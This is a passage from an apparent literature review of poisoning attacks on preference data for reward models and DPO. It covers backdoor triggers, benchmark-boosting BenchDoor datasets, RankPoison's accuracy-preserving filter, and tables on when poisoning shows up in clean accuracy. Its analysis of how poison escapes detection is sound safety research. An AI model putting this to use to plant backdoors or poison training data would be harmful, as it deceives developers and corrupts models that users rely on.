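| 5% | 4.26 | 5.80 | 3.57 | 6.85 | 6.27 | 7.23 |

Selection clearly helps at every rate here, especially the low ones. The main claim is that poisoning a selected 0.5% of the data, or about 212 pairs, is as effective as poisoning 4% to 5% chosen at random. This is nearly right for Llama 2, and GPT-4's ratings support it (3.42 for 0.5% selected, 3.43 for 4% random). For Mistral and Gemma, 0.5% is much less effective than that, and the attacker needs about 1%. At 0.1%, selection made no consistent difference for Llama 2.

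With random flips, DPO and PPO were about equally vulnerable, at poisoning rates of around 4% to 5%, although the title suggests that DPO is easier to poison. The attacker's advantage against DPO comes from choosing which pairs to flip. Rando and Tramèr's oracle attacker chose pairs on a similar basis, but did little better than random selection against a separate reward model.

The attacker needs a clean policy and access to the whole dataset, and the best pairs for attacking one model may be useless against another. Mistral and Gemma share 22% of their top 0.5% of pairs, while Llama 2 shares almost none with either. Without a trigger, the attacker has to poison about 25% of the data even when selecting the best pairs, roughly half as much as when flipping pairs at random.

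Neither measure covers clean behaviour. The reward gap compares the poisoned policy with itself, so if its ordinary responses also became more harmful, the gap would shrink and the attack would look weaker. Pathmanathan and colleagues computed implicit rewards for the entire training set to choose which examples to poison. The same calculation on held-out pairs would have given the clean accuracy of every poisoned policy, but they don't report it.

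### Poisoned data that raise a benchmark score

An attacker who publishes a dataset wants developers to use it, and developers like data that improve their scores. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (October 2026) exploits this incentive with BenchDoor datasets, which must both plant a backdoor and raise the trained model's benchmark score. Attackers could exploit reward model leaderboards in a similar way.

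The main experiments use supervised fine-tuning on single correct answers rather than preference pairs. In one of them, 5% of the training examples teach the model to pick option A whenever brackets surround the option labels. Qwen2.5-3B's score on the unmodified MMLU knowledge test rises from 61.3% to 63.6%, and the backdoor works on 95.8% of new questions that contain the trigger.

A smaller experiment with DPO is closer to the other studies here. The researchers took two models fine-tuned on HH-RLHF and trained them on its preference pairs, including the poisoned 10% that favour negative responses about AI. The benchmark score is a helpfulness win score against the responses people had preferred.

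| Model | Helpfulness before DPO | Helpfulness after poisoned DPO | Negative answers about AI, before | Negative answers about AI, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 39.4 | 40.4 | 1% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.2 | 76.5 | 1% | 7% |

Qwen's score rose by 18.3 points even though a tenth of its training pairs were poisoned, so a developer who saw only this score would think the data was good.

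The experiment compares the poisoned model with the model before DPO, not with one trained by DPO on only clean pairs. The other 90% of the pairs are clean and should make the model more helpful. Training on only clean pairs might have raised the score by 20 points, or by 16. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether the poison lowered ordinary performance, raised it or had no effect.

The fine-tuning experiments suggest that poisoning reduces clean performance. As the researchers raised the poison rate, gains on the unmodified benchmark shrank in all three tasks. Scores stayed above the starting point, so a before-and-after comparison would show only an improvement. The researchers ran each configuration once, and Pythia's one-point gain in the DPO experiment may be noise.

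The models learned the poisoned preference on the training pairs despite their low rates of negative answers. After DPO, Pythia gave the attacker's response the higher probability in 98.7% of the poisoned pairs, up from 6.5%, and Qwen did so in 99.6%, up from 1.3%. But DPO rewards a policy for making one response more likely relative to another, and both can remain unlikely. A test on preference pairs, clean or poisoned, can therefore poorly predict what a DPO policy will write.

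Filters that look for strange or difficult examples don't catch this kind of poison. In the fine-tuning experiments, the poisoned examples had a lower loss than the clean ones after training, because the backdoor is a simple rule that the model learns quickly. The researchers suggest removing the examples with the lowest loss instead. Pathmanathan and colleagues tried this on DPO data with a poison rate of 5%. Discarding the 10% of pairs with the lowest loss removed about 60% of the poison when the attacker had selected which pairs to poison, but missed most of it when the attacker had chosen the pairs at random.

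## The poison rate at which clean accuracy first moved

Clean accuracy fell visibly at a poison rate of 0.5% in one study but still hadn't fallen at 10% in two others, so the rate alone is a poor guide to whether poisoning will visibly lower clean accuracy. The table lists the cases from lowest to highest rate, as a share of training pairs unless the row gives another denominator.

| Poison rate | Study and attack | Reward model | Test pairs | Clean accuracy, before → after | Attack success | Visible trace |
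|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*, chatbot safety | LLaMA-7B | – | Not printed | Target outscores nearly 100% of rivals | Unknown |
| 0.5% | Shi and colleagues, *SAFER*, flips chosen by features | Llama 3.2 1B; 3B | 740 (RewardBench Safety) | 92.3% → 83.1%; 94.9% → 86.9% | The fall itself | Clear |
| 0.5% | Rando and Tramèr, SUDO | LLaMA-2 7B; 13B | About 2,200 | 73.1% → 74.5%; 76.6% → 75.0% | Triggered accuracy 42.5%; 45.1% | None |
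| 0.5% to 5% | Pathmanathan and colleagues, selected flips | None (DPO) | – | Not reported | Reward gap 1.62 to 7.23 | Unknown |
| 1.0% (5.1% of prompts) | Baumgärtner and colleagues, SHP | FLAN-T5 XL | 18,409 | 72.6% → 72.7% | Planted response preferred 89.8% | None |
| 2% | Duan and colleagues, images | Two image reward models | – | Not reported | Concept preferred 88% to 100% | Unknown |
| 3% and 5% | *PoisonBench* | None (mainly DPO) | – | Not reported | 0.7 to 81.9 points for inserted mentions | Unknown |
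| 4.6% (2.3% of prompts) | Baumgärtner and colleagues, HH-RLHF | FLAN-T5 XL | 2,354 | 71.8% → 71.8% | Planted response preferred 87.8% | None |
| 4.6% (2.3% of prompts) | Baumgärtner and colleagues, HH-RLHF | FLAN-T5 Large | 2,354 | No baseline → 70.5% | Planted response preferred 73.6% | Unknown |
| 5% | Wang and colleagues, RankPoison, PKU-SafeRLHF | LLaMA-7B; 13B | Not stated | 69.92% → 68.95%; 70.15% → 68.94% | Longer response wins 50.2%; 49.9% (about 42% before) | Small |
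| 5% | Wang and colleagues, RankPoison, HH-RLHF | LLaMA-7B | Not stated | 60.17% → 60.87% | Longer response wins 53.1% (42.6% before) | None |
| 5% | Wang and colleagues, RankPoison without its filter | LLaMA-7B | Not stated | 69.92% → 65.76% | Longer response wins 51.7% (41.5% before) | Clear |
| 6.3% | Entezami and Naseh, hate speech | DistilBERT; GPT-2 | Not stated | 65.74% → 63.66%; 66.65% → 65.61% | Plots only | Probable; doubtful |
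| 10% | Rando and Tramèr, SUDO | LLaMA-2 7B; 13B | About 2,200 | 73.1% → 74.1%; 76.6% → 75.2% | Triggered accuracy 27.2%; 28.4% | None |
| 10% (denominator not stated) | Shi and colleagues, *BadGPT* | DistilBERT | Not stated | 92.72% → 92.47% | 97.23% | None |
| 10% | *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* | None (DPO) | – | Not reported, and no baseline trained on clean pairs | Negative answers about AI 7% and 30% | Unknown |
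| 18.8% | Entezami and Naseh, hate speech | DistilBERT; GPT-2 | Not stated | 65.74% → 59.90%; 66.65% → 63.01% | Plots only | Clear |

The attacks with SUDO, "cf" and brand names have no visible effect on clean accuracy, even at their highest poison rates of 10%, 10% and 4.6% respectively. RankPoison at 5% lowers it by about one point on PKU-SafeRLHF and not at all on HH-RLHF. In the hate-speech study, DistilBERT's accuracy has probably started to fall by the time the poison rate reaches 6.3%, and is clearly lower from 12.5%. The feature-based attack in *SAFER* clearly lowers accuracy at 0.5%, as does RankPoison without its filter at 5%.

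The table gives the lowest poison rates at which anyone saw clean accuracy fall. None of these rates is a threshold, because a study with lower rates or finer steps might have found a fall at a lower rate.

### Whether the test set touches the target

The attacks that showed no change in clean accuracy all have targets that are rare or absent in ordinary test pairs, while RankPoison, *SAFER* and the hate-speech attack target something the tests contain. This fits the dilution formula, but the studies also differ in their models, data and kind of poison.

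The version of RankPoison that lengthens answers only to "How" questions is a better test, because Wang and colleagues scored one reward model separately on questions with and without that trigger. Clean accuracy fell from 70.97% to 60.15% on the "How" questions and rose slightly, from 69.72% to 70.09%, on the others.

The paper doesn't report the poisoned model's overall accuracy. The unpoisoned model's subgroup results suggest that 16% to 19% of the test pairs contain the trigger. Overall accuracy would then be 68.2% to 68.5%, a fall of about 1.5 percentage points. A developer could easily overlook a fall of that size, but not an 11-point fall on one common type of question. If the trigger had been a nonsense word, it would not have appeared in the ordinary test set, so testing on that set would not have revealed the damage.

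Clean accuracy can still fall when the test set contains no examples of the attack's target, because the attack can affect more than its target. In *SAFER*, flipping the pairs with the widest reward gaps ruined the Chat score, although all the training pairs were about safety. DistilBERT also lost more accuracy than the hate-speech pairs alone could account for.

### Whether the attacker protected accuracy

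Only RankPoison has a filter designed to preserve clean accuracy. Removing it more than quadrupled the drop in clean accuracy, so the filter is a good explanation for why RankPoison's drop was small.

The filter's effect on clean accuracy depends on which model it uses. Because an attacker may not have an unpoisoned reward model, Wang and colleagues also measured the gap between two responses with the moderation model Beaver-Dam-7B. Clean accuracy then fell to 65.40%, slightly lower than with no filter. This is likely because responses that a moderation model rates as equally harmful can still differ in ways that the annotators noticed, so flipping those pairs would lower accuracy.

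The policy from this version gave fewer harmful answers than the one from ordinary RankPoison (8.31% versus 9.90%), even though its reward model was 3.6 points less accurate. But the attacker had filtered the data with Beaver-Dam-7B, the same model that later judged whether the answers were harmful.

Filtering can't explain the other cases in which clean accuracy showed no detectable change. Rando and Tramèr's oracle attacker did roughly the opposite of RankPoison by flipping the pairs whose responses differed most in harmfulness. Baumgärtner and colleagues didn't select pairs to protect accuracy either.

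A developer can also accidentally reverse the drop in clean accuracy without removing the effects of the attack. As a defence against RankPoison, Wang and colleagues deleted the 5% of training examples with the highest loss and retrained. Clean accuracy returned to 69.93%, almost the same as the unpoisoned model's 69.92%, but the longer response still won in 49.45% of pairs, and the share of harmful answers rose from 9.90% to 11.96%.

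### Whether false labels contradict honest ones

In the backdoor and brand attacks, every poisoned pair carries a mark, such as SUDO or a brand name, that lets the reward model treat it separately. The flipped pairs in RankPoison, *SAFER* and the hate-speech attack have no such mark, so their labels contradict the unpoisoned labels on similar prompts. These three attacks each lowered accuracy in at least one setting.

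Contradicting honest labels is not enough to move clean accuracy much, though. Random flips also contradict them, but they are spread thinly, and at 5% they changed clean accuracy by less than half a point in each of Wang and colleagues' three main comparisons.

The loss of accuracy seems to depend on how concentrated the flipped labels are. If the "How" attack still flips 5% of all pairs, and "How" questions also make up 16% to 19% of the training data, then 26% to 31% of the labels on those questions are false. Even random flips lowered accuracy on "How" questions by 8.3 points. RankPoison lowered it by 10.8, although Wang and colleagues had made its filter stricter. The filter apparently protects accuracy only while enough correct labels remain on similar pairs.

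Most cases in the table fit both this explanation and the one about the test set, because the marks that prevent contradiction are also missing from ordinary test pairs. A narrow attack with unmarked flips would distinguish the two explanations. *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning* includes such an attack but reports no accuracies for its poisoned models. The cases that report accuracy suggest that clean accuracy moves only when the false labels dominate some kind of judgment and the test measures that judgment.

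### What random label noise costs

Experiments with random label noise show how much accuracy a reward model would lose to poisoned labels if the attacker had no target. The most useful is by Wu, who flipped 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the 160,800 training labels in HH-RLHF. He ran each condition with five random seeds for DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and three for Gemma 2 (2 billion). He tested all 56 reward models, including some trained on targeted flips, on the same 8,552 pairs.

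At the lowest poison rate, 10%, accuracy fell by 0.9 points. The poisoned model's verdict differed from the unpoisoned model's on 11.3% of the test pairs, so about 6.1% went from right to wrong and 5.2% from wrong to right. Some of these changes would happen without poisoning, because two unpoisoned models also disagree with each other. Given these changes, the standard error of the difference is about 0.36 points. The fall is therefore about 2.5 standard errors, which is detectable, particularly as it is an average over repeated runs. On Rando and Tramèr's 2,200 pairs, the same fall would be little more than one standard error.

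The loss grows faster than the noise rate. DeBERTa is still above 61% with 30% of labels flipped but drops to chance at 50%, so the last 20 points of noise cost at least eleven points of accuracy. A straight line between zero and 10% should therefore overestimate the losses in between:

| Random flips | Estimated loss of clean accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1% | At most about 0.1 points |
| 5% | At most about 0.5 points |
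| 10% | 0.9 points (measured) |

At 5% poison, RankPoison without its filter lowered accuracy by at least eight times as much as random noise would by this estimate. DistilBERT lost 2.1 points at 6.3%, more than three times the estimated loss from random noise, although its very small training set may be part of the reason. The contrast is largest for *SAFER*, where about 510 well-chosen flips lowered the smaller model's accuracy on the Safety section by nine points, while some 16,000 random flips lowered the accuracy of Wu's model on HH-RLHF by less than one. Of Rando and Tramèr's two models with 10% poison, the larger scored 1.4 points below its unpoisoned counterpart, which is compatible with a true loss of 0.9 points. The smaller scored one point above its counterpart, which sampling error alone would be unlikely to produce if the true loss were 0.9.

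The size of the loss is only roughly similar in other experiments. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, trained reward models on graded labels such as "slightly better" and "significantly better". The average RewardBench score fell from 84.3% to 80.4% with 25% noise and to 75.7% with 50%. A model trained on 50% flipped labels should do no better than guessing, so "noise" here probably means replacing a label with a random one, which would still favor the right response about half the time. The two noise rates would then correspond to about 12.5% and 25% flipped labels. The loss of 3.9 points at 12.5% would still be much larger than Wu's 0.9 at 10%.

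The choice of test may explain the difference. Most RewardBench pairs have one plainly better response, so a good model starts with higher accuracy there than on HH-RLHF and has further to fall. Noise may also damage skills that the model learns only indirectly from the preference data. Random flips seem to have lowered the Chat score in *SAFER* this way.

The reward model introduced in *PaTaRM* (2025), which judges responses against written rubrics, scored higher on RewardBench with 10% to 20% of its labels flipped than with none. The paper attributes the gain to mild noise keeping the model from relying on superficial patterns, but ordinary variation between training runs could also explain it. With 50% flipped, a standard reward model in the same experiment did no better than chance, as in Wu's experiment.

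Accuracy understates the effect of noise on the scores. Wu estimates that the average gap between the chosen and rejected responses halves at 16.3% random flips for DeBERTa and at 32.6% for Gemma. This supports the guess that random flips made Wang and colleagues' policies more harmful by shrinking the score gaps, though both of Wu's estimates are well above the 5% flip rate that Wang and colleagues used.

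Real labelling errors aren't spread evenly either. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) finds noise in public preference datasets whatever the source of the labels, and argues that complex or ambiguous prompts have more of it. Wu tested uneven noise by flipping the labels on either the 30% of pairs with the narrowest score gaps or the 30% with the widest. Flipping the narrow-gap pairs changed 40% of DeBERTa's predictions, nearly as many as flipping a random 50% of pairs, while flipping the wide-gap pairs changed only 23%.

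This is hard to reconcile with the poisoning studies, in which RankPoison protects accuracy by flipping close pairs and *SAFER* causes damage by flipping clear ones. The difference in poison rates may explain the conflict. RankPoison flips a fifth of the pairs that can pass its filter, so most close pairs keep their original labels. Wu reversed every pair in the group, which left the model no correct labels to learn from on close pairs, and these are common in HH-RLHF. RankPoison's poor result on "How" questions is consistent with this explanation, because a far larger share of the labels there are false.

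### Why the rates are hard to compare

The order of the table depends on how the amount of poison is measured. If the table were sorted by the share of poisoned prompts, the two attacks by Baumgärtner and colleagues would swap places, since the SHP attack has the lower rate by pairs and the higher one by prompts. Sorting by the number of poisoned pairs would change the order more. Rando and Tramèr's 0.5% is 212 pairs, Entezami and Naseh's 6.3% is 387, *SAFER*'s 0.5% is about 510, and RankPoison's 5% could be as many as 16,500. The count matters to an annotator who can mislabel a few hundred pairs, but the reward model's behaviour probably depends more on the proportion of false labels among similar pairs, which no study reports.

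None of the poisoning studies in the table reports several unpoisoned models trained on the same data with different seeds, so every "before" figure could be unusually high or low. Wu's experiment shows that repeating training runs is practical, at least with small models.

The models are also old and small. The largest reward model in the table has 13 billion parameters and dates from 2023. Size made no consistent difference to Rando and Tramèr's results, and the larger model in *SAFER* lost only slightly less than the smaller one. It took twice as much random noise to halve Gemma's score gap as DeBERTa's, but the two models differ in design as well as size. These comparisons are too few to predict how poisoning would affect a current reward model.

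Even the unpoisoned data contain many doubtful labels. Participants in a separate experiment by Wu agreed with the HH-RLHF labels on only 56.1% of pairs. Wu also recounts that a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, one of the datasets in *PoisonBench*, affected the preferred response in nearly half of all examples, and that people found it only by manual inspection, months after release. In *SAFER*, deleting the 4% of training pairs with the weakest safety signal raised the Safety score by 1.9 points in the smaller model and 1.6 in the larger. A small amount of poison therefore adds to a much larger number of existing errors, and the same amount might be easier to detect in cleaner data.

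Most of the test sets come from the same source as the training data, but the researchers kept the poison out of them. Results from Baumgärtner and colleagues can be used to estimate the accuracy a developer would measure by holding out part of a poisoned dataset as the test set. On held-out pairs of the three injected kinds, mixed as in the HH-RLHF attack, the poisoned reward models match the attacker's labels about 84% of the time and the unpoisoned model about 52%. If such pairs made up 4.4% of the test set, the poisoned models would score 72.3% on average and the unpoisoned one 70.9%, so poisoning would appear to improve accuracy.

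Publication probably favours attacks that don't reduce clean accuracy. Wang and colleagues built RankPoison to avoid a noticeable loss, and Rando and Tramèr list safe behaviour without the trigger among their attacker's goals. Researchers with these goals would be more likely to redesign an attack that lowered accuracy by ten points than to publish it. The clear falls in the table come from work with other aims. *SAFER* set out to lower the score, Wang and colleagues removed the filter to show why it was needed, and Entezami and Naseh assumed an attacker who controls the training platform. The many rows with no visible fall are therefore good evidence that an attacker can avoid one, but weak evidence about how often a careless attacker would.
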